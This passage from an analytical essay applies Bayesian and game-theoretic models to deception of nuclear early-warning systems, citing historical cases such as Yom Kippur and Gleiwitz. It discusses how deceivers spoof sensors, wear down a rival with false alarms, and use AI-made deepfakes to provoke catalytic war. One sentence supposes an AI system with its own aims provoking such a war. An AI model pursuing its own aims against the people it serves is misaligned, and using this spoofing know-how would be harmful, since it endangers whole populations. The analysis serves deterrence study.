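The same rule is simpler when written in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *d* / (*a* + *m*), which is 9,900 without a deceiver and 900 with one. Eliminating accidental alarms while the deceiver remains raises the multiplier only to 990. Once *m* is much larger than *a*, engineers can barely improve the multiplier by reducing *a*.

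The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. A daily chance of attack of 1 in 1,000 adds up to a 30 per cent chance within a year, which would fit only a very severe crisis. If the daily chance is one in a million, an alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being real, even when nobody is trying to deceive. This is roughly why calm relations with Moscow helped American officers to doubt the alarm of November 1979.

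A deceiver therefore has a reason to raise a government's estimate of the chance of attack before faking an alarm. If staged preparations persuade the government that the daily chance has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, an alarm it would have judged 1 per cent likely to be real becomes 91 per cent likely. The government should resist this conclusion if it suspects that the same people arranged both the preparations and the alarm. But the two would reach it through different agencies, perhaps weeks apart, and would seem to confirm each other.

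### When launching costs less than waiting

The government's decision depends on the probability *q* that the alarm is real and on the loss from each possible mistake. If it launches before impact and the alarm is false, it starts a nuclear war by mistake and suffers a loss *C*. If it waits and the attack is real, it suffers a loss *L* that launching would have avoided. Because launching doesn't stop missiles already in flight, *L* covers mainly the weapons that would be destroyed on the ground and whatever the government could have achieved with them.

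The expected cost of launching is (1 − *q*)*C*, and the expected cost of waiting is *qL*. Launching is cheaper when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which rearranges to

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the launch threshold. A state with a reasonably secure second-strike force loses little by waiting, so it might judge that *C* is nine times *L*, which makes its threshold 0.90. If nobody is faking alarms, the probability of attack is 0.91, just above the threshold, and the state launches. If it knows about the deceiver, the probability is 0.47 and it waits.

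A state whose whole force sits in a few silos and airfields might judge that *C* is only 0.8 times *L*, which gives a threshold of 0.44. If it puts the probability of a real attack at 0.47, it launches, even though it thinks the alarm is probably false. Few outsiders would agree that losing its missiles is worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake, but a regime that expects a disarming strike to destroy it might think so.

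Launching on an alarm gains such a state an average of *qL* − (1 − *q*)*C* per alarm compared with never launching, and this is what the warning is worth to it. For the vulnerable state, the gain is 0.84*L* if nobody fakes alarms and 0.05*L* if the deceiver is at work. The deceiver removes almost all the benefit of the warning system, but the state still launches because the average gain is positive.

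A government that has never considered spoofing does worse, even if its sensors and arithmetic are as good as anyone's, because it leaves *m* out of the formula. It still puts the probability of attack at 0.91 when the true figure is 0.47. With a threshold of 0.90 it launches, and the true expected loss from launching is 4.7*L*, ten times the expected loss from waiting.

A government that does include *m* must estimate it, and small differences in the estimate can determine whether it launches. For the state with a threshold of 0.90, a rate slightly above one manufactured alarm in 100,000 days, or about 270 years, is enough to stop a launch. The vulnerable state would launch if *m* were 1 in 1,000 but wait if it were 1.14 in 1,000. Nobody could estimate *m* that accurately, because a manufactured alarm may never have happened.

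Doubt about alarms also helps a real attacker. A state that has decided to wait because *m* is high will also wait when the missiles are real, so an adversary planning a strike might want a reputation for spoofing. This is the main argument against relying on the threshold alone, because the calculation holds *p* fixed, whereas defenders of launch on warning say that readiness to launch keeps *p* low. Their argument is strong for a state that could not retaliate after an attack, but much weaker for one with submarines at sea, because an attacker would expect retaliation whatever the state did in the first half hour.

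Less drastic responses have far lower thresholds. If starting bomber engines on a false alarm does a hundredth of the harm it would prevent in a real attack, the threshold is about 0.01. Both 0.91 and 0.47 are far above that. So a deceiver who could never provoke a launch might easily provoke an alert, and the other side would detect it.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the state now has a satellite and a radar and treats an alarm as serious only if both report an attack. Each detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives an accidental false alarm once in 10,000 days. If their errors are independent, both will detect the same attack 98 per cent of the time, and both will give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days. If no one is faking alarms, a joint alarm is almost certainly real.

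As before, the deceiver tries on 1 day in 1,000 and always fools the satellite. The radar's value depends on how often the same attempt also fools the radar.

| Warning system | Manufactured alarms that pass | Probability that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no deceiver | none | 0.91 |
| One sensor, deceiver | 1 day in 1,000 | 0.47 |
| Two sensors, no deceiver | none | 0.99999 |
| Two sensors, radar fooled in 1 attempt in 100 | 1 day in 100,000 | 0.99 |
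| Two sensors, radar fooled in 1 attempt in 10 | 1 day in 10,000 | 0.91 |
| Two sensors, one attack fools both | 1 day in 1,000 | 0.50 |

If the deceiver has to forge a separate signal for the radar and usually fails, the second sensor restores most of the confidence that spoofing destroyed. If one intrusion can corrupt both reports, for instance because they pass through the same computer, the second sensor only rules out accidental false alarms. Officers who believed the reports were independent would then put the probability of a real attack at 0.99999 when it was really 0.50, so the second sensor can make a government more confident in a fake.

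The radar also helps when it detects nothing. If the satellite reports an attack but a working radar detects nothing, and the deceiver fools the radar only one time in ten, the probability of a real attack is about 1 per cent.

Jamming takes this help away. Suppose the satellite reports an attack and somebody jams the radar, and that real attackers and deceivers jam radars equally often. The jamming almost rules out an accident but does not help the officers tell an attacker from a deceiver, and the probability that the attack is real is 0.50. If officers think real attackers are more likely to jam, they should put the probability higher, which gives a deceiver another reason to jam.

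### A deceiver who adjusts

So far *m* has been a fixed rate, but a deceiver chooses how often to fake an alarm and considers how the receiver will respond. Suppose that he loses *c* on each attempt, including the risk of exposure, and gains *G*, which is larger than *c*, if the receiver launches. If the receiver launches on every alarm, the deceiver will fake alarms as often as he can, and alarms will become so unreliable that the receiver should ignore them. If the receiver ignores every alarm, the deceiver has no reason to fake any, and alarms become credible again.

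The receiver can't settle on always or never launching, and the deceiver can't settle on always or never faking. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the receiver launches on a share *c*/*G* of alarms, which leaves the deceiver indifferent about whether to fake one. The deceiver fakes alarms just often enough to lower the probability that an alarm is real to the launch threshold. Although no government would decide on a nuclear launch at random, the receiver's randomness can represent the deceiver's uncertainty about what the receiver would do.

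With the numbers above, the deceiver would fake an alarm about once in 100,000 days against the state with a threshold of 0.90, and slightly more than once in 1,000 days against the vulnerable state. The vulnerable state faces over a hundred times as many fakes because it is willing to act on weaker evidence. An alarm has no value to either state in deciding whether to launch, since each is exactly indifferent between launching and waiting, and so does no better than if it had resolved never to launch on warning. The alarm still raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 0.90 for the first state and 0.44 for the vulnerable one, which is useful for getting bombers off the ground or leaders into shelters.

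### Cheap talk and the D-Day game

Faking a missile attack on sensors is difficult and risky. Trying to deceive an enemy with words is much easier, but game theory predicts that a rational enemy will ignore them. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford 2019), a set of lecture slides by Vincent Crawford, an economist at Oxford and the University of California, San Diego, explains why. If a message contained information about the sender's plans, the receiver would use it to do better. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the sender would then do worse, so he would be better off sending messages unrelated to his plans. In equilibrium, cheap talk between opponents carries no information, so the receiver ignores it and is not fooled.

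Yet people do deceive their enemies with words and cheap props. To explain this, Crawford modelled the Normandy landings as a game, first in slides (Crawford 2001) and then in a journal article (Crawford 2003), both titled *Lying for Strategic Advantage*. The Allies choose where to attack and the Germans choose where to concentrate their defence. The Allies gain nothing if they meet the defence. They gain more from landing unopposed at Calais than at Normandy because the crossing is shorter. With Crawford's illustrative value of 1.4 for Calais, the Allies' gains, which are also the Germans' losses, are as follows.

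| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

If everyone is fully rational, both sides randomise. The Allies attack Normandy 58 per cent of the time and the Germans defend Calais 58 per cent of the time, so the Allies gain 0.58 on average. Before the attack, the Allies can send a message about where they will land, but in this version of the game it makes no difference. Crawford treats the dummy army in south-east England as such a message, because it cost very little compared with a real one.

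Crawford then supposes that some players on each side are naive. Some naive defenders believe the message, and others assume it is a lie and do the opposite. Naive attackers may lie or tell the truth, but all of them attack Calais, because each expects to fool the defender and wants the larger prize. The other players are sophisticated, meaning they reason fully and know roughly how common the naive ones are.

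Suppose that 45 per cent of possible German commanders believe the Allied message, 15 per cent do the opposite of what it suggests and 40 per cent are sophisticated. If a sophisticated Allied planner feints at Normandy and attacks Calais, only the believers will be in the wrong place, and he will gain 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63. If he feints at Calais and attacks Normandy, he will gain 0.85, because the sophisticated commanders will defend Calais too.

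The sophisticated German defends Calais, even though he knows the army opposite it may be fake, because wrongly defending Normandy would be worse. He cannot tell whether he faces a naive planner who is telling the truth or a sophisticated one who will land at Normandy. If the two are equally likely, his expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if he defends Calais and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 if he defends Normandy. A vulnerable state that launches on an alarm it thinks is probably false reasons the same way.

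This outcome depends on the mix of players. Crawford finds that if believers are three times as common as those who do the opposite, and liars three times as common as truth-tellers, the outcome holds as long as fewer than 58 per cent of defenders are believers and fewer than 26 per cent of attackers are sophisticated. When sophisticated players are common on both sides, the result is the same as if no message had been sent. Nobody knows the real proportions in 1944, and Crawford concedes that the history was much more complicated. But his model explains why the Allies would feint at the better beach and land at the worse one, which the fully rational version leaves to chance.

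A receiver who automatically assumes that alarms are fake can still be deceived. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, another of Crawford's examples, the defeated general Cao Cao must choose between an easy escape road and a terrible one. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the terrible road and waits there. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a bluff, takes that road and walks into the ambush. Similarly, if an attacker knew that a government dismissed certain patterns as signs of spoofing, it could make a real attack show those patterns.

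Experiments suggest that people are more trusting than the theory of rational opponents predicts. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, published in 2010, in which a sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver earned most by choosing the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version. When the gap was 2, a rational receiver should have ignored the report and chosen 3 every time. The senders exaggerated, but their reports still carried information, and the receivers believed them more than they should have. The more the two sides' interests differed, the less information the reports conveyed.

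Warning officers are used to false alarms and are probably harder to fool than these players. But the experiments are more relevant to national leaders, who may face such a situation only once, with no chance to learn from repetition.

A good record does not prove that a source is honest either. In a 1985 model that Crawford summarises, the economist Joel Sobel showed that an enemy who wants to be believed should tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to make one lie worthwhile. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an informant works for the enemy. If enemy informants are as accurate as honest ones until the decisive day, a hundred accurate reports should leave that estimate at 10 per cent. The British built up Garbo's credibility in much this way.

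### Feints that cost something

An attacker gives up more when he deceives his rival by moving real troops to the wrong place. In *Feints*, the economists Hendricks and McAfee (2006) model an attacker who divides a fixed force between two places, one of which matters more to him. The defender doesn't know which. He receives a single imperfect signal about where the larger force is, and then divides his own force. Every soldier the attacker sends to the wrong place is missing from the right one.

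If the signal is poor, the attacker always keeps more than half of his force at his real target and sends a small part to the other, which is enough to confuse the defender. Hendricks and McAfee put the Normandy landings in this class. If the signal is good, a small diversion achieves nothing, and a large one would fail if the attacker always made it, because the defender would take the signal to mean the opposite. So the attacker sometimes sends everything to the real target and sometimes sends more than half to the other, and the defender cannot tell which he is doing.

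In both cases the defender puts more of his force where the signal points. Unlike cheap talk, the signal usually carries some information, because resources spent on deception are unavailable for the attack. (The exception is a defender who cares only about his average result and has a good signal. In equilibrium the signal then leaves his beliefs unchanged.)

Better detection can sometimes help the attacker. Suppose each side has a force of 1, the attacker cares about only one of two places, and the score is his force there minus the defender's. When the signal is almost useless, the defender splits his force equally, the attacker sends nearly everything to the real target, and the score is about ½. At one intermediate signal quality the score falls to zero, but it rises to about ¼ as the signal becomes nearly perfect. The defender then puts three-quarters of his force where the signal points.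 If the attacker sends everything to the real target, he faces three-quarters of the defender's force and scores 1 − ¾ = ¼. If he sends just over half to the other place, he has almost half at the real target against a quarter of the defender's force, and again scores about ¼. The score rises because a reliable sensor detects a feint as well as it detects a real attack, so the attacker needs only just over half his force to produce the false signal.

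Crawford argued, in response to an earlier draft of the model, that the fake army of 1944 took so few resources that it was closer to talk than to a large diversion of troops. He also objected that the model did not explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and not at Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee report that an earlier version allowed one place to be easier to attack and that this did not change the pattern of behaviour. This does not fully answer Crawford, because the attacker in their model still chooses his target at random.

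In both models, an attack always comes and the defender only has to guess where. A government receiving an alarm must also consider that nobody is attacking, and that the evidence may come from someone with no troops to divert. The resources needed for a feint protect the government more against staged preparations, which tie up trains, fuel and reservists, than against an intruder who alters data.

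### Being right on average

A rational receiver's beliefs are right on average, and this limits what any deceiver can do. In the example with one sensor and a deceiver, an alarm sounds on about 2 days in 1,000, and the government then puts the chance of an attack at 0.47. On the other 998 days, the chance drops to about 1 in 100,000, because the system would probably have detected an attack. Weighted by how often each kind of day occurs, the average is 1 in 1,000, the same as the government's initial estimate.

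A deceiver cannot change that average. If he fakes more alarms, each one becomes less convincing. At one fake every hundred days, the probability that an alarm is real drops to 0.09, and even the vulnerable state stops launching.

The same fact limits how often he can succeed. Suppose the government believes with probability 0.90 or more that an attack is under way on a share *f* of days. Those days contribute at least 0.90 × *f* to the average, which is 1 in 1,000, so *f* can be no more than 1 in 900. The attack must be real on at least nine-tenths of those days. If a state launches only when the probability reaches 0.90, at most one in ten of its launches could therefore be a response to a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.44, the limit is five in nine.

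These limits describe a long series of launches, which no state is likely to have. A government that is right about missile attacks nine times in ten could still be wrong the first time, and there might be no second. If it were wrong, millions of people would die even though its beliefs were perfectly rational.

Expected-cost reasoning counts the disaster of a mistaken launch as part of *C*. If a government judges that disaster to be 99 times as bad as *L*, the loss from waiting through a real attack, its threshold is 0.99, and a single sensor never provides enough evidence. The weakness is that a frightened leader would have to judge *C* and *L* in minutes. A leader who believes his missiles are about to be destroyed may greatly overrate what they could still achieve, and so set his threshold too low.

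### What the receiver has to know

The limit on deception holds only if the receiver knows who might want to deceive him, what they can do and roughly how often they would try. The models also assume shared priors, so both sides start from the same probabilities before either learns anything privately. In a real rivalry, one government may think war is likely while the other has never considered it. If the true daily chance of attack is 1 in a million and a suspicious government believes it is 1 in 1,000, that government will put the probability that an alarm is real at 0.91 when the correct figure is about 0.01. Soviet leaders in 1983 may have made this kind of error.

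The most demanding assumption is that the receiver has thought of every possible trick. Bayes' rule only shifts belief among explanations the receiver has considered. The designers of the Soviet satellite system had not considered that sunlight on high clouds could trigger a false alarm. The resulting false alarm was an accident, but a deceiver would look for such gaps.

A cautious government could allow for tricks that it has not imagined. If it assumes a 1-in-10,000 chance of one each day, in addition to an equal chance of an accidental alarm, the probability that a single-sensor alarm is real falls from 0.91 to 0.83. That is below the 0.90 threshold, so a state that had been ready to launch would wait. But no evidence fixes the size of this allowance, and a large enough one would justify ignoring any alarm.

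Geist (2023), a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, analyses camouflage, concealment and deception in Bayesian terms in an appendix to *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. In the notation used here, concealment lowers *d* and fakery raises *m*, and both reduce how much an alarm should change the receiver's mind. Concealment also makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. If the system detects only half of attacks, a day without an alarm lowers the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 if it detects 99 per cent.

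Geist argues more broadly that more data will not remove this uncertainty. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's book by Karadeniz (2025), traces this argument to the limits of reasoning under uncertainty. Lin (2025), in another review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains that using data of doubtful quality requires a theory of which data to ignore or discount. That theory has to come from outside the data, since any evidence for it may be unreliable too. For a warning system, *m* is such a theory, because a thousand more sensors would not reveal how many of them an adversary had compromised.

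Lin adds that the computation can become unmanageable. Many different situations may fit the same reports, and checking which ones do can take longer as the reports accumulate. If a deceiver might have forged any combination of 30 reports, there are more than a billion possibilities to consider. Lin notes that this is the worst case. Approximate answers are often much easier to calculate, but they rely on simplifying assumptions that an adversary would try to make false.

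The figure for *d* is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from tests and simulations, not real attacks. In 2019 Geist and Marjory Blumenthal argued in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, that methods for spotting forged signals need genuine examples for comparison, which an adversary can withhold. He can also add signs of forgery to his real communications. A receiver who had learned to discount anything with those signs would then discount the orders for an actual attack.

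## Who gains from a rival's false alarm

How often a government should expect a faked alarm depends on who would want to cause one. Its nuclear rival has a strong reason not to, because a state that convinces a nuclear power it is under attack invites retaliation. Suppose a false alarm has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch, and the launch would kill 50 million of the rival's own people. Each attempt would then kill 5,000 of them on average, and few deceptions would be worth that. Rivals have also treated each other's false alarms as a danger to themselves. After the American false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain.

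This argument nearly rules out a rival who wants to provoke a launch. It is weaker for one who wants a smaller reaction, such as an alert, and believes he can keep it small. It does not apply to someone who expects the retaliation to fall on another country.

### Learning how the rival reacts

An alarm makes a government reveal part of what it would do in a war. In PALLADIUM, the CIA used ghost aircraft to draw Cuban fighters into the air while it listened. A false missile attack would reveal much more. Anyone monitoring American forces during the false alarm of 3 June 1980 could have learned how fast bomber crews started their engines and that an airborne command post in the Pacific would take off. Both facts would be useful to someone planning to destroy those bombers on the ground.

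But the more a deceiver wants to learn, the more dangerous the test becomes. Testing how an air-defence crew treats one intruder risks an aircraft or a ship, while testing what a president does when satellites and radars both indicate an attack means bringing the president to the point of deciding how to respond. If the rival discovers the trick, it will change the procedures the deceiver has just learned. Accidents also reveal some of the same information without any deception, and American newspapers soon reported the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The wish to learn how a rival responds therefore explains provocations against radars and air defences, but it is a poor reason to fake a nuclear strike.

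### Teaching a rival to ignore alarms

A state that plans to attack can use false alarms to wear out its victim. The standard example is Egypt's surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973, which began the Yom Kippur War.

Israel had been receiving warnings for nearly a year. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes reports that President Anwar Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of that month. Prime Minister Golda Meir called her advisers together, and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan said he expected local shooting along the Suez Canal early in 1973. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft able to strike inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, a scholarly article, Libyan and Iraqi aircraft that reached Egypt in April met the condition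 about aircraft. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, and in May Israel carried out a mobilisation that histories usually describe as costly.

Egypt held exercises near the canal from May to August, and each time Israel prepared for battle but no attack came, according to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026). Sadat claimed in his memoirs that he had staged the May and August alarms on purpose, and that Dayan later complained of mobilising twice at a cost of ten million dollars each time. But Sadat had an interest in making his planning look clever, and he may instead have postponed a war he was considering.

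In September Egypt began another exercise and called up reservists, which worried Israel again. On 4 October it started sending them home. The next day Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, told the general staff that the chance of war was "lower than low", according to The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*. That afternoon, just over 21 hours before the war began, his service received a warning that it was coming. Reservists made up two-thirds of Israel's battlefield strength, and most were still at home when the attack began.

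Repetition alone should not have been enough to cause this. Suppose Israel at first thought every possible share of real alarms, from none to all, was equally likely. After *n* false alarms in a row, the probability that the next one is real is 1/(*n* + 2), so four false alarms lower it only to one in six. If a needless mobilisation cost ten million dollars and being caught unready cost fifty times as much, the formula for the launch threshold gives a threshold for mobilising of about 2 per cent. The probability would have fallen below that only after about fifty false alarms. The war killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers, so the real threshold was probably lower.

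Zeira argued that the economy could not bear a mobilisation every time Arab armies massed, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. But Israel also relied on a secret source and on its theory of what Egypt needed before it would fight. The article cites the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, who wrote that the country's leaders believed certain "special means" of detection were operating and would give almost infallible warning. He accused Zeira of misleading them, because nobody had switched the system on. If he is right, the leaders took the lack of a warning from an inactive system as evidence that no attack was coming. The false alarms mattered because they made mobilising look expensive to people who already had other reasons to feel safe.

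A nuclear power could copy Egypt's method with troop movements, naval patrols or missile exercises, which are easy to repeat and which it would conduct anyway. It could not safely do the same with false reports of missiles in flight, because each one carries some risk that the rival will launch and gives the rival's engineers another chance to discover how the trick works.

### Making a rival doubt its own sensors

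An attacker also gains if the victim distrusts a true warning and waits. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) helps to test this motive with a model of deterrence under unreliable evidence, developed with cyberattacks in mind. In the model, one state defends itself against several possible attackers, at most one of which gets the chance to attack. The defender then receives a signal, which can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker.

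The model sets the penalty for retaliating against an innocent state at 1. If retaliating against the guilty one is worth *y*, the defender retaliates when it thinks a suspect is guilty with a probability above 1 − *y*. This cutoff works like the launch threshold. The attacker compares his gain with how much an attack would increase his chance of suffering retaliation, since false alarms may bring him some retaliation even if he does nothing.

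One of the paper's examples has a single potential attacker. An attack sets off the signal three times in four, and the signal also appears one time in four when he does not attack. He gains a third as much from attacking as he would lose from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if he is at least as likely to have attacked as not. In equilibrium he attacks a quarter of the time, so a signal is as likely to be false as true, and the defender retaliates after two signals in three. Attacking therefore raises the attacker's chance of suffering retaliation from one in six to one in two, and the added expected loss equals his gain from attacking.

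Nobody manufactures alarms in this model, but we can use it to calculate the effect of doing so. If fake alarms raise the false alarm rate from 1/4 to 3/8, the attacker can attack a third of the time before a signal becomes as likely to be true as false. If they raise it to 1/2, deterrence fails completely. Even if the defender retaliated after every signal, attacking would raise the attacker's risk of retaliation by only 1/4, from 1/2 to 3/4, which is less than his gain of 1/3. He would face so much retaliation without attacking that restraint would hardly protect him.

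That last result also weakens the motive, because an attacker who floods a rival with false alarms suffers the retaliation they provoke. He might accept a cyberattack or a border raid, but he could not accept nuclear retaliation unless he were sure that the rival had already stopped believing the alarms.

Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose the defender learns to recognise a clue that only a real attack leaves, and that appears in a quarter of attacks. The old ambiguous signal now follows only half of attacks. Because a real attack might well have left the clue, the defender treats the ambiguous signal alone as weaker evidence of an attack and retaliates less often after it. The attacker then attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty about who attacked is usually a mistake. Their result assumes that the attacker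 knows what the defender can detect, and a defender that improved its sensors secretly could only gain.

An adversary can create distrust without a false alarm. While Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers and sabotage by insiders. But the adversary cannot be sure that distrust will paralyse its rival. A government that no longer believed its early warning might send more submarines to sea, which would make everyone safer. It might also keep bombers in the air, let officers launch without orders from the capital, or decide in a crisis to strike first because it expected no reliable warning.

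### Provoking a pretext

At Gleiwitz and Mainila the attackers faked assaults on themselves. A state can also frighten its rival into a real reaction and then cite it as a reason to fight. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, take an example from Daniel Ellsberg, the American analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers. He said that naval patrols returned to the Gulf of Tonkin on 28 January 1965 with "the mission of provoking an attack". Baliga and Sjöström add that the mission succeeded, but this is doubtful because the attack for which President Lyndon Johnson ordered reprisals on 7 February struck an American base at Pleiku, in the central highlands, and not the ships.

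Setting off a rival's false alarm to get an excuse for war makes some sense before a limited conventional war. It would be self-defeating before a nuclear strike, because the alarm would send the rival's bombers into the air, its submarines out of port and its leaders into shelters. A government that only wanted an excuse could invent an attack on itself with much less risk.

### The history of catalytic war

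A third party that sets two nuclear powers against each other can avoid retaliation if nobody discovers its role. Strategists of the 1950s and 1960s called the result a catalytic war, after the catalyst that starts a chemical reaction but is itself unchanged. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, listed it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) as one of the ways a nuclear war could begin, along with accident, miscalculation and deliberate choice. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), Egyptian crews bomb Washington and London in Soviet-built aircraft, and the West retaliates against the Soviet Union before anyone discovers the mistake.

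According to an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, the fear in those years was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened. The deceiver would have needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it that looked like somebody else's, which became harder once warning satellites could detect where a missile had come from. William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address", which a computer virus generally does not.

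(Political scientists also use the word for something different, a small nuclear state's plan to make a powerful ally step in by threatening to use its weapons or reveal that it has them. South Africa had such a plan in the 1980s.)

James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy who wrote the essay, argues that the old idea deserves another look because a third party no longer needs a bomb. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an admiring review of his book *AI and the Bomb*, treats this as one of his main additions to deterrence theory. Any state or group able to use AI against other countries' information could endanger nuclear stability.

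### Johnson's three scenarios

In Johnson's first scenario, a non-state group deceives two nuclear rivals at once by altering data, flooding social media or spoofing. Each government thinks the other is responsible. One of them believes an attack is about to begin and strikes first.

The second scenario takes place during a period of tension. Someone floods social media and public mapping sites with false satellite images and location data that appear to show one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The rival cannot tell whether the material is genuine, its generals press for action, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

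In the third, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake video of another country's commanders planning a surprise attack. The hackers leak it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of that country's rival, and the rival attacks. The country in the video, now afraid of losing its leaders and its chance to strike first, escalates quickly.

Each story needs the same sequence of events. The third party must forge the evidence and get it to the decision-makers. The decision-makers must fail to discover the forgery in time and must blame the country the third party wants blamed. Their leader must then attack that country, not just put forces on alert, and that country must respond with nuclear weapons.

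Forging the evidence is now the easiest part. Getting it to officials is also possible, since a chatbot's error about a Chinese ship reached an American operation in 2026 without anyone planting it. It is harder to judge whether the evidence would survive officials' checks. Moving launchers take hours or days to become a threat, so a government could use that time to look for them with its own satellites or ask the other side. Johnson concedes that software might expose the forgery and that the accused state might reassure its rival privately. A country with few satellites and no trusted channel to its rival would be less likely to discover the forgery.

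Officials can blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers through a connection in Abu Dhabi. Investigators first suspected Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the hackers were three teenagers in California and Israel. The case resembles Johnson's first scenario, which also has a crisis, a misleading trail and an obvious suspect. But the United States had time to investigate and nothing forced it to act first, so it did not attack Iraq over the intrusion.

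The decision to attack is the weakest part of all three stories. Johnson moves from suspicion to a pre-emptive strike in one sentence, citing pressure, bias and fear. Nuclear-armed states have often believed that a rival was preparing something terrible, and they responded by raising their own readiness. None has ever attacked another's nuclear forces because of a warning. A pre-emptive strike also makes sense only if it would destroy most of the rival's weapons, which few states could expect.

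A deceiver would have to make and deliver the evidence, avoid exposure, misdirect blame, provoke an attack and provoke a nuclear reply. If each of these five stages had an even chance of success, the plan would work about 3 per cent of the time. That estimate is too high for peacetime, when provoking an attack would be especially hard, but it might be too low for a severe crisis, which would make every stage easier. A deceiver who stayed hidden could also try repeatedly.

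The catalyst would also have to want the war, even though fallout and the collapse of trade would reach him too. Johnson mentions groups with an apocalyptic worldview, and an AI system with its own aims might have fewer reasons to fear the consequences. A government with two enemies would more likely want a crisis that distracted them, or a war that stayed conventional.

Third parties have already caused crises of that kind. In December 2001 militants attacked India's parliament, and India mobilised for war. Baliga and Sjöström say Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI, sponsored the attackers, which Pakistan denies. Pakistan's President Musharraf had sent troops to the Afghan border after the attacks of 11 September and was trying to suppress militant groups. He now moved the troops to face India, which relieved the pressure on the militants. A third party therefore benefited from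 frightening two nuclear powers, although the attack was real and not a false alarm.

### A provocateur everyone recognises

Baliga and Sjöström's model explains why India and Pakistan may not have been able to defeat the provocation by ignoring it, even though both knew that somebody wanted them to fight. Two leaders, A and B, each choose to be hostile or peaceful without knowing the other's choice. Hostility could mean deploying troops, acquiring weapons or going to war. Each leader loses an amount *c* if he is hostile, and only he knows his own *c*. He also gains μ if he is hostile while the other is peaceful, and loses *d* if he is peaceful while the other is hostile.

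| | Other leader hostile | Other leader peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| **Peaceful** | −*d* | 0 |

If a leader thinks the other leader will be hostile with probability *p*, hostility is his better choice when *c* is less than μ + (*d* − μ)*p*. When *d* is larger than μ, fear of hostility makes a leader more hostile.

Suppose each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.2 and *d* = 0.6. A leader whose cost is below 0.2 is hostile whatever the other does, and one whose cost is above 0.6 is always peaceful. Everyone in between is hostile only if he thinks the other is likely enough to be hostile. Because a fifth of leaders are certain to be hostile, those with costs up to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 will also be hostile. That raises the probability of hostility to 0.28, which raises the cutoff to 0.312, and so on until the cutoff *x*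 satisfies *x* = 0.2 + 0.4*x*, which gives one third. Each leader is therefore hostile with probability one third, compared with one fifth if he knew the other was peaceful. Schelling (1958) had already asked, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, whether two rational players could multiply each other's fears in this way.

The model also includes a provocateur in A's country who wants A to be hostile and B to be peaceful, and everyone knows this. He knows A's cost, and all he can do is make a public gesture. Baliga and Sjöström compare this gesture to Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000.

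A provocation makes B more hostile, which the provocateur dislikes, so he makes one only if it will change A's mind. B knows this, so when he sees a provocation he concludes that A was wavering and is about to turn hostile. B then becomes hostile too unless his cost is above 0.6. A therefore expects B to be hostile with probability 0.6, and is hostile himself if his cost is below 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44. The provocation thus turns a wavering A hostile, as B concluded, without deceiving anyone.

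With these numbers, the provocateur acts when A's cost is between about 0.34 and 0.44, which happens about one time in ten. His silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A is not one of the waverers, who would otherwise have been peaceful. This makes both leaders slightly more hostile than they would have been without him. The probability that both stay peaceful falls from 44 per cent to 36, and that both are hostile rises from 11 per cent to 18.

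Both leaders, however hostile, would be better off without the provocateur. In another equilibrium everyone ignores him, but neither leader can bring this about alone. A leader's promise to ignore the provocation is not credible, because even one who planned to be hostile would want the other to believe it. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who does not react may look weak at home. If reacting makes a leader popular enough, the equilibrium in which everyone ignores the provocateur disappears.

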